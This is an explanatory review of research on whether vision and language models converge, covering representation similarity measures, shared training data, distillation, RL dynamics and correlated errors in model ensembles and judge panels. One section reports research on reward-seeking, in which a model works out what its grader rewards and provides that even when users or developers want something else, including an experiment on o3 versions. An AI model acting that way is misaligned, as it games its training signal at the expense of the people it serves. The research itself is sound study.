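Suppose cows and meadows each appear in 10% of scenes, and both appear in 4%. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln(0.04/(0.1 × 0.1)) ≈ 1.39. If every photograph and every caption recorded its scene completely, a vision model and a language model would both learn this value. Real captions leave out most of a scene, and no photograph fully conveys a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues therefore suggest that representations may match only as far as the inputs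 share information.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" relies mainly on two comparisons. The first sorted 78 vision models by how many of 19 classification tasks each could solve. Models that solved more tasks were more alike in which images they represented as similar. However, 61 of the 78 were ResNets, nearly all trained on different image collections, many of them artificial. If most of the weak models were among these ResNets, they may have differed from each other because of their training images rather than their lower ability.

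The second comparison used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. Vision models received the images and language models the captions, and the score measured how closely an image's neighbours matched its caption's. Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, and more detailed captions also raised the score. The highest score was about 0.16, well above the chance level of 0.01 but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this reflects weak alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

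### How a model's size inflates similarity

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger models can seem more similar without being so. The first is width. The expected CKA between two unrelated representations is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions in each and n is the number of inputs compared. In the Wikipedia comparison, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8. The nearest-neighbour score largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends on n and the number of neighbours, k, but not on d.

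The second is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 40-layer models give 1,600, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
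2. Shuffle which caption belongs to which image, with the same shuffle for every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat this many times and set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Calculate (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or use 0 if the observed score is below the threshold.

Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.25 with a threshold of 0.10, and a pair of large models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.28. Both calibrated scores are 0.17, so the apparent increase came entirely from size.

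Gröger and colleagues applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, so most of the trend disappeared, though perhaps not all of it. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that concentrates on nearby inputs showed no alignment after calibration, so the models shared neighbours without placing them at similar distances. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

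Shuffling does not correct for everything that varies with model size. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that language models differ in how consistently they represent different captions of the same scene, and that this consistency changes with scale. With only one caption per image, the inconsistency acts as noise and lowers the score. Correcting for it changed the ranking of models and the interpretation of scale trends on two datasets.

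### What converges

Unlike the nearest-neighbour score, CKA covers all pairs of inputs and uses the strength of their similarity. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a score that covers the whole set of inputs but does not compare distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. For n inputs, the tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

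In the five-photograph example, both trees link cow to sheep, sheep to horse, horse to tractor and tractor to lorry, so the score is 1. But the link from horse to tractor is 7 units long in model A and 1.5 in model B.

On the same 204 pairs of models, You and colleagues found that the calibrated tree score, like the nearest-neighbour score, generally rose with model size. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. Part of this correlation is built in, because the tree always includes the link from each input to its single nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, so the tree score is less global than it may seem.

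They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that falls as the two models' distances, d₁ and d₂, diverge:

weight = exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)| / t)

You et al. first put the two models' distances on a common scale, then weight each matching link by how closely its lengths agree. A smaller tolerance t makes the comparison stricter. At t = 0.1, a link that is 20% longer in one model counts for only 16% of a full match, and the nearest-neighbour score kept 39% of its value on average and the tree score 35%. Some drop was inevitable, since the weights can only lower a score. More importantly, both scores rose less with model size as the tolerance shrank. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and across the whole set, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

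Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether even the neighbourhoods that models share are local. With only 1,024 items to choose from, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% and may have little in common with it. In a collection of millions, a vision model can match an image of a car to one of the same type in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption to one about the same make of car.

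Koepke and colleagues kept k, the number of nearest neighbours compared, at ten and enlarged the collection to 15 million image–caption pairs. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Fewer than one neighbour in a hundred matched, though this is still far above chance. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so the larger number of inputs alone doesn't explain the fall. When k grew with the collection to stay at 1% of its size, the score for the vision–language pair held steady. Vision and language models therefore share broad categories but not finer structure.

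The trend with capability also depended on how many nearest neighbours were compared. With a million image–caption pairs, better language models no longer aligned more closely with vision models on the ten nearest neighbours, though they still did on the nearest 1%. In the original set-up, newer language models also aligned less closely than the earlier trend predicted. On four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, a line fitted to the older models was a worse predictor of the newer models' alignment than the newer models' average. The trend partly continued on two older language benchmarks. This test held the vision models fixed, so it doesn't rule out further convergence if both kinds of model improve.

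Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from comparing models of the same modality, whose representations are already very similar. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models detailed captions of ImageNet photographs and compared how the models ranked the distances between captions within each category. The rankings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, even across model families. But the similarly accurate language models that Goel and colleagues compared agreed only a little more than chance predicts. The two studies used different models and inputs, but together they suggest that similar representations don't guarantee similar errors.

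### From representations to decision strategies

Two models can represent the same inputs as close together and still use different rules to classify them. The ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues studied represented shape but mostly classified by texture. Another network could have almost the same representation and classify by shape.

Networks can also give the same outputs with very different internal representations. Braun and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its internal activations for 1,024 of the digits, plotted together, looked like a picture of two elephants. The adjusted network still gave every training image the same label as before.

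Different outputs are more informative about representations than similar outputs are. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* notes that if two models give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the difference. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity if it is defined very strictly, to cover everything needed to reconstruct the input. This is a much stronger condition than sharing a few neighbours.

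Goel and colleagues treat similar mistakes as a proxy for similar internal mechanisms. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) tested this link directly in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18 on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and extracted the 50 main patterns of variation from each copy's last hidden layer. They counted patterns from different copies as the same feature if the patterns correlated strongly across images. Among pairs of copies with more features in common, the minimum number of shared errors was higher. Pairs with few common features varied widely in how many errors they shared, and some shared many. In this experiment, similar representations therefore predicted shared errors more reliably than the reverse.

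In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested 24 similarity measures in a similar way. In one test, they trained ten models that differed only in random seed and checked whether pairs with less similar representations also gave less similar outputs. In another, they added an artificial shortcut to the training data, varied how often it indicated the correct label, and checked whether models had more similar representations when their shortcuts were equally reliable. The table gives results for two of the measures.

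| Test and measure | Graph network (GraphSAGE) | Language model (BERT) | Image network (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output differences: neighbour overlap | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with output differences: CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Separating shortcut groups: neighbour overlap | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Separating shortcut groups: CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

In the shortcut test, a score of 1 means perfect separation, so both measures detected every difference in shortcut training among the image networks. They did much less well with BERT. The test inputs had randomly assigned shortcuts, so a network that relied on shortcuts would tend to group inputs by shortcut instead of by content. A subtler difference in strategy might change the representations less. No measure did best in every test, and some of the 24 correlated with output differences in the wrong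 direction.

The correlations between similarity in representations and similarity in outputs are modest, perhaps because models that differ only in seed don't vary much. Xu and colleagues found a stronger relationship across more varied systems, but Usama and Chang found a slight tendency in the opposite direction in language models. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports consistent trends between CKA and how models behave when they interact, which is different from whether they make the same errors.

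None of these studies measures both representations and errors as capability rises. Models could become more similar in both because newer models learn from more of the same data, even if neither change causes the other.

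## How shared data, distillation and post-training make models alike

Developers of the most capable language models collect similar web text, train on other models' outputs, reward similar kinds of answers and use similar reinforcement learning methods. Any of these could make models alike even if capability had no effect. In a regression by Kim and colleagues, accurate models still shared more wrong answers after controlling for whether the models came from the same company or had the same architecture. But controlling for company doesn't account for web pages or teacher models that several companies share.

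Greater capability can also strengthen the effect of shared training data, because a more capable model learns more of what the data contain, including the mistakes. The most direct evidence concerns post-training, in which developers train a text-predicting model to follow instructions and solve tasks.

### The same mistakes in everyone's data

Two models can learn the same misconception from the web without training on any of the same pages. Suppose 60% of the pages that answer a question give the same wrong answer. If two developers each collect a random half of all the pages that answer it, both training sets will contain the wrong answer more often than the right one. The image networks that Meding and colleagues trained on different samples of ImageNet also tended to make errors on the same images, with a κ of about 0.7.

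More capable models may share such mistakes more often. Suppose a weak model learns the majority answer to 70% of questions like this one, and a strong model learns it for 95%. If their errors are otherwise independent, two weak models will both give the wrong majority answer to 49% of these questions, and two strong models to 90%. The strong models could still be more accurate overall, because the majority answer is usually right, but more of their remaining errors would coincide. This overlap would require both capability and shared data.

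The best evidence that data matter comes from image models. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found the least overlap between equally accurate models that differed in both training data and method. The equivalent experiment with language models would be expensive. Kuai and colleagues point out that when benchmark questions leak into training data, models' scores and their agreement both rise, so leakage alone could make agreement seem to grow with capability.

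### Copying another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Kuai and colleagues cite work by Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) showing that students' outputs often keep identifiable traces of their teachers. This happens even when the developer has access only to the teacher's text.

An experiment by Goel and colleagues gives an idea of how many mistakes pass from one model to another. For 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, they trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new questions, and trained a larger model on those labels. Each question had two possible answers, so if both models were wrong, they had made the same mistake. For comparison, they trained each larger model on correct labels.

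On questions that the small model got wrong and the comparison model got right, the student repeated the small model's mistake about 44% of the time if the question was in its training set and 28% of the time if it was not. Some of the 28% is noise, since retraining a model on a different half of the correct labels changes about 10% of its answers. The higher figure for training questions suggests that the student also copied individual wrong labels. The training method reinforced the student's own confident answers, so training it only to imitate the small model might pass on more errors.

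This experiment shows that distillation can transmit mistakes, but not how much distillation contributes to the capability trend. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, which excludes most direct copying, but both models in a pair could still have learned from the same third model.

Developers also share methods of distillation. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes training a specialist teacher model for each domain and then distilling all the teachers into one model. He lists DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models as examples. If each developer trains its own teachers, using the same method does not by itself train one company's model on another's answers.

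### Instruction tuning and preference data

Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the language model to score highly. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The ideal result of this training is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

A smaller β lets the reward change the model more. Suppose one model uses a river in 30% of its metaphors for time and a thief in the rest, while another uses a river in 50% and a weaver in the rest. The two pick the same image 15% of the time. If both developers' raters prefer the river by one point and β is 0.5, the river's odds rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 in each model. The models then use the river 76% and 88% of the time, and they pick the same image 67% of the time. A mild preference shared by both sets of raters is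 enough to make the models more alike, even though neither has copied the other.

Reward models may also give different scores to responses that people consider equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores correlated less with the average human rating among responses that people rated about equally. Part of that drop is inevitable, because any correlation shrinks when the responses differ less in quality. But if a reward model does score one of several equally good answers higher, training will make the others rarer. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues (2024) in which a model's programs varied less than the code it had learned from, and varied even less after training on human preferences.

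In a preliminary check, Goel and colleagues compared base models, which had only learned to predict text, with instruction-tuned models. Similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among the tuned models on both benchmarks. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data.

They also tested whether a different architecture makes models less alike. Most language models are transformers, which relate each piece of text to all the earlier ones. Mamba models instead update a running summary as they process the text. The table gives κp for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and similar accuracy.

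| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon transformer and Llama | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon transformer and Mistral | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon Mamba and Mistral | 0.01 | 0.06 |

All five pairs are more alike in their tuned versions, and κp is roughly four to seven times higher for pairs from different companies. This comparison is the study's closest thing to a before-and-after test of post-training. However, κp also rises with models' confidence, which tuning may have increased.

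Goel and colleagues conclude that a new architecture may not be enough to increase diversity. Their figures could also mean that it does help, since the Mamba model's κp with Llama and Mistral is less than half the Falcon transformer's, both before and after tuning. But the comparison includes only one Mamba model, from one company, so it isn't conclusive.

### Repetition within a model and sameness between models

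Jiang and colleagues studied how much models narrow their answers when many answers would be good, which multiple-choice tests can't measure. They used 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. They use the term "Artificial Hivemind" for two separate effects, repetition within a model and similarity between models.

Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, but Alibaba developed both, so this match is weaker evidence that models from different developers converge.

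Jiang and colleagues also pooled 50 responses from each of 25 models and picked out the 50 most alike. These came from about eight models on average. They would all come from one model if every model had a style entirely its own, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 if the models were interchangeable. Nobody has measured the same number for 25 people.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how similar two responses to the same request are when they express different ideas. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages Jiang and colleagues found between models. But the pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, so some of the similarity they found remains unexplained.

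The original study's main example was a request for a metaphor about time, and the responses appeared to form two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models and found a river in 80.5% of the responses and a weaver in 13.6%. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the responses from the original study. The models converge on one idea, but they may be reproducing a habit of human writers, who have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Jiang and colleagues leave the causes open and name pretraining data, alignment training and contamination among the candidates.

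### Fewer routes to a right answer

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers needs neither a teacher nor human raters. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers measure the result with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p per attempt:

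pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's problems. Suppose that before training, a model has a 40% chance per attempt of solving each problem in the easier half and a 2% chance for each problem in the harder half. Suppose also that training raises the first probability to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%.

| Attempts (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
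|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 10 | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt per problem, but the original model can solve more problems with many attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of solutions the base model could already produce, whereas distillation could add new ones.

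Later work disputes how general this is. A high pass@k can come from luck, since random guessing on questions with four options gives a pass@10 of 94%. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a mathematics answer as right only if the reasoning was also right. The trained model then stayed ahead of its base model even with many attempts. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It solved some problems that its base model failed on every attempt, so reinforcement learning doesn't always limit a model to what it could already do.

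Pass@k also counts solved problems rather than distinct solutions, so two models with the same score can differ in how varied their solutions are, as in the database experiments by Moussa and colleagues.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives an equation that helps to explain the loss of variety. Without its noise terms, the change in the probability π of a solution path i in one training step is:

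Δπ(i) = η · π(i) · f(i)

Here η is the step size. The fitness f(i) is the sum of the rewards of all the paths the model might take, each weighted by its probability and by how much reinforcing it also reinforces path i. A common method therefore has an advantage, because its paths both start with more probability and reinforce each other more.

Suppose a model uses algebra in 60% of its attempts at a problem and a diagram in 30%, and fails in the other 10%. Both methods always work, and reinforcing one has no effect on the other. In a simplified version of the equation, a step that increases the weight of algebra by 30% increases the weight of diagrams by only 15%. After rescaling to total 100%, the shares are 64% for algebra, 28% for diagrams and 8% for failures. Accuracy has risen, but the model uses diagrams less often even though they always work.

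Chance makes this worse for rare methods. If a model uses a method in 5% of its attempts, a batch of eight attempts has a 66% chance of not including it, and training can't reinforce a solution the model hasn't tried. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* also illustrates these "rich-get-richer" dynamics and how they depend on the model's starting point.

Reinforcement learning will make two models more alike if both start with a preference for algebra, perhaps because they learned from similar textbooks, but it can make them less alike if one starts out preferring algebra and the other diagrams.

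Training runs that start identically can diverge if the reward does little to constrain them. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) ran reinforcement learning 60 times on the same small Qwen model, with the same prompts in the same order. The model graded its own answers without any criteria. All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Some of the resulting models claimed human-like feelings, and one produced strings of hyphenated words. Zhong calls it a toy project. Rewards from a program that checks for right answers would leave much less room to diverge.

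### Varied training and strategies that work everywhere

Reinforcement learning can also spread traits that the reward doesn't target. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If the trait score of each answer stays fixed, the change in the average level of the trait in one step is:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s is an answer's trait score, and ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose half of a model's answers begin by restating the question, and 60% of these are right, compared with 40% of the others. If one training step makes each answer's probability proportional to its chance of being right, ω is 1.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. The share of answers that restate the question rises from 50% to 60%, even though the step didn't reward restating itself. If the same trait is correlated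 with right answers in several companies' models, it could become more common in all of them.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) examines more generally which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, worked with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research on Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures these pressures. The framework predicts that, with total computing power held constant, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and provides that.

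Variety might have this effect because it reduces how often each narrow habit can be reinforced, but not how often a general strategy can. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training steps, split evenly across ten environments. A habit that works in only one environment can be reinforced about 100 times, while a general strategy can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. With 1,000 environments, the habit can be reinforced only once, but the limit for the general strategy is unchanged. A general strategy that starts out very rare can therefore become dominant if the training is varied enough. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more variety it needs to become dominant.

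Lambert reports that developers now train agents in around a million environments and that reinforcement learning on balance uses more computing power than pretraining. If the prediction holds, models from different companies could converge on the same general strategies without sharing any data. This resembles the argument that many tasks have few workable solutions, but here the training process selects the strategy, which may not be the one the developer wanted.

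Evidence from real models is mixed on whether reinforcement learning makes them favor what their grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of o3 that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in reinforcement learning favored the rewarded behavior more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the LessWrong user vigji tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so neither result refutes the other. Neither experiment tested whether different models become more alike.

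### The cost of keeping models varied

The simplest way to get more varied responses is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor on 15 models and 12 topics. The most effective one told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. They measured variety by effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the responses differ. With the poet prompt, effective rank rose by 66% within the average model but by only 26% between the models' average responses, so the prompt did more to reduce repetition within each model than to make the models differ.

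Under the strongest rewordings, the share of the most common idea also fell, from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be classified. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure whether the rewordings made the responses worse.

Changing how a model picks its words did less to vary its responses. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which its inventors designed to allow more variety without producing nonsense, but 61% of response pairs from the same model still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result is weak evidence about other methods, because people who rated min-p's output in its inventors' study did not find it more diverse.

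Changing the training can preserve variety with little downside, as Moussa and colleagues did with their replay method. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that the weights of models specialized for different tasks lie close together around those of a pretrained model. Its method randomly changes the pretrained weights, tests the resulting models and combines the predictions of those it selects, so even models derived from the same pretrained model can contribute different skills.

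Image models lost less accuracy when they learned from different data than when they were forced to give up useful cues. ALIGN made different errors from an ImageNet network of similar accuracy, while removing both UrbanCars shortcuts lowered accuracy by almost nine percentage points. But ALIGN required a second large dataset. For language models, Goel and colleagues describe making one less similar to others without harming its capabilities as an open problem.

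## Correlated failures and the value of ensembles

An ensemble combines the answers of several models, usually by a vote or an average. It helps only if some models are right where others are wrong, so overlapping errors reduce its value. In recent tests, large panels of language models were equivalent to about two independent voters, and the best single model often matched or beat the panel.

### What voting promises

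The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for voting, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each has the same probability of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right more often than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine and 98% with 25.

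If all the voters copy one member, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many voters there are. Most real panels fall between full copying and full independence. Suppose the voters all copy one member on a random 39% of questions and vote independently on the rest. The majority of nine voters will then be right on 0.39 × 70% + 0.61 × 90% = 82% of questions, and adding more voters could not raise this above 88%.

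The effective number of votes expresses this loss as a panel size. Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let v be the variance of one score. The average of n independent scores has variance v/n. If k scores all correlate with each other at φ, their average has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. Setting the two equal gives:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with φ = 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same φ could never raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

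### A panel of nine judges

That φ comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven companies. In the main test, MNLI, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The test had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and the most common label counted as the right answer. SNLI is a similar test. In AlphaNLI, the model chooses the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench it chooses the better of two responses.

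| Test | Panel vote | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

The panel's vote fell 7 to 22 points short of what independent judges with the same error rates would achieve. It beat the best judge only on MNLI, by a margin well within noise. But a user needs labelled data to know which judge is best. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, so someone choosing a judge at random would gain 4.5 points on average by using the panel instead.

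Hard items could explain some of the shortfall. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed, because estimating it from the models' own failures would be circular. With items sorted into three levels, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. With ten levels it explained 13.5%, and on every dataset at least 66% remained unexplained.

Kohli also simulated panels of ten people by drawing at random from the 100 people's labels. These panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The simulated people vote independently on each item, so their panels lose votes only because some items are more ambiguous than others. The models lost considerably more.

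A shared interpretation of the labels might account for part of the difference. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, and about half of the confusions on those items came from answering "contradiction" too often. The models may apply that label more broadly than the annotators did. This can't explain the result on RewardBench, though, where φ was 0.44.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. φ was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a φ of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average φ to 0.46. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, except for one unstable method that did better on RewardBench but worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

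When all nine MNLI judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. On this evidence, a unanimous answer deserves more trust than a disputed one, but much less than it would if the judges were independent, because nine independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong. In *Scaling Sameness*, the Gradient Institute advises treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign in ambiguous or novel situations.

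### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. They conclude that the correct answers are present among the models' responses, but that voting can't recover them because the models' errors are correlated.

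The 98.4% figure doesn't support this, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of the questions.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best member even when errors are uncorrelated. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, the majority is right 87% of the time. Accuracies on the Colombian panel also varied widely, from 57.7% to 90.5%, but the panel had 15 members. If their errors had been independent and each member had been equally likely to be right on every question, the vote would have been about 98% accurate. Correlation, including the part due to hard questions, must therefore explain most of the gap between 98% and the actual 84.3%.

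The wrong answers provide more direct evidence. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though this figure is inflated if it includes questions that only one model failed. Flaws in the test caused some of the shared failures. Two of the ten hardest questions were about a document the models had not received, and another had a faulty answer option.

### Averaging estimates

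Averaging numerical estimates can cancel errors when some estimates are too high and others too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that this rarely happened in their study of Fermi problems. If the true answer is one million and a model's estimates scatter around ten thousand, averaging removes the scatter but leaves an answer 100 times too small.

They split each error into a part shared by all of a model's attempts at a problem and a part specific to one attempt. For the typical model, the shared part accounted for 90.6% of the variance. With 0.906 in place of φ, thirty attempts are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.10 independent ones. The error of a team of thirty copies was a median of 1.7% lower than that of a single copy. If the attempts had been unbiased on each problem, the reduction would have been 74–79%.

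Letting the copies debate made them agree without making them much more accurate. Over three rounds, the spread of estimates within teams of five fell by 93%, but the shared error barely changed. Averaging and debate together reduced the error by 2.1% and used fifteen times as much computation as a single answer. In a second set of experiments, copies that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much.

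A team of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than the average team made up of copies of one of them. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures tested significantly beat a team of copies of the most accurate model. Among five-model mixtures, a team's error depended almost entirely on its members' accuracy (a correlation of 0.98) and hardly at all on how strongly their errors correlated (−0.10).

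All these models were fairly small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and answered without extended reasoning. Averaging can help more when a model's attempts vary widely. On a short test about counting objects in containers, averaging thirty attempts reduced one model's error by 21.7%.

### The error floor

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a limit on what any number of correlated models can achieve. In their model of true-or-false questions, each language model j has a hidden score on each question:

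Zⱼ = √ρ·U + √(1 − ρ)·ξⱼ

U is a random influence that affects all the models, ξⱼ affects only model j, and both follow the standard bell curve. The model answers wrongly if its score falls below a threshold, set so that this happens with probability ε. As the panel grows, the individual influences average out, and the majority is wrong whenever √ρ·U alone falls below the threshold. The error rate therefore approaches:

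floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers does better. They estimated an average ρ of 0.55 for 12 models on medical questions. With that ρ and an individual error rate of 20%, the floor is Φ(−0.84/0.74), or about 13%.

In this example, a hidden correlation ρ of 0.55 gives a φ of about 0.33. A panel whose members all copied one model on a random 33% of questions would have the same φ, but its floor would be only 0.33 × 20% = 6.6%. So two panels with the same effective number of votes can have very different floors, depending on how their errors cluster.

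### When an ensemble still helps

Small, carefully chosen ensembles can still beat their best member. Turkmen and colleagues built ensembles one model at a time, each time adding the model whose answers added the most information about the correct label, given the answers already collected. On the medical questions, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with about 16.9% for the best single model. On MMLU, six models had an error rate of 14.1%, compared with about 15% for the best one. These gains are small, and choosing the models required thousands of labelled questions.

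The method mostly chose strong models from different companies. A rule that put more weight on avoiding similar answers chose much weaker models and did worse. Using all 13 models on MMLU raised the error to 17.1%, partly because the combining rule had to learn what each of the 8,192 possible patterns of answers implied.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues gained far more accuracy, about seven percentage points, by combining the image models ResNet-50 and ALIGN. The two models were equally accurate but had learned from different data with different methods, which is rarely true of leading language models.

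### Correlated errors can still mean fewer joint failures

The formula from Gorbett and colleagues implies that models can converge while joint failures become less frequent. Two independent models that each err on 30% of cases will both fail on 9%, but two models that each err on 5%, with an error correlation (φ) of 0.5, will both fail on only 2.6%. Even two identical models, which always fail together, will have fewer joint failures than the independent pair if each errs on less than 9% of cases.

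| Error of each model | φ | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Share of one model's errors that the other avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 70% |
| 15% | 0.5 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 43% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.25% | 48% |

The middle row shows that halving the error rate can help very little if φ also rises. In the last row, joint failures are rare, but the second model is a weaker safeguard than its accuracy suggests. A hospital that assumed the models fail independently would expect both to fail in one case out of 400, but both would actually fail in one out of 38.

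The total number of joint failures also depends on how much people use the models. If better models led people to hand over 1,000 decisions instead of 100, the number of joint failures would rise from 9 to 26, even though the joint failure rate would fall from 9% to 2.6%.

### When competing employers share a ranking

Correlation can also matter when the models belong to different organisations that never combine their answers. Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that two employers can make worse hires by adopting a shared algorithm, even if it is more accurate than either employer's own judgement.

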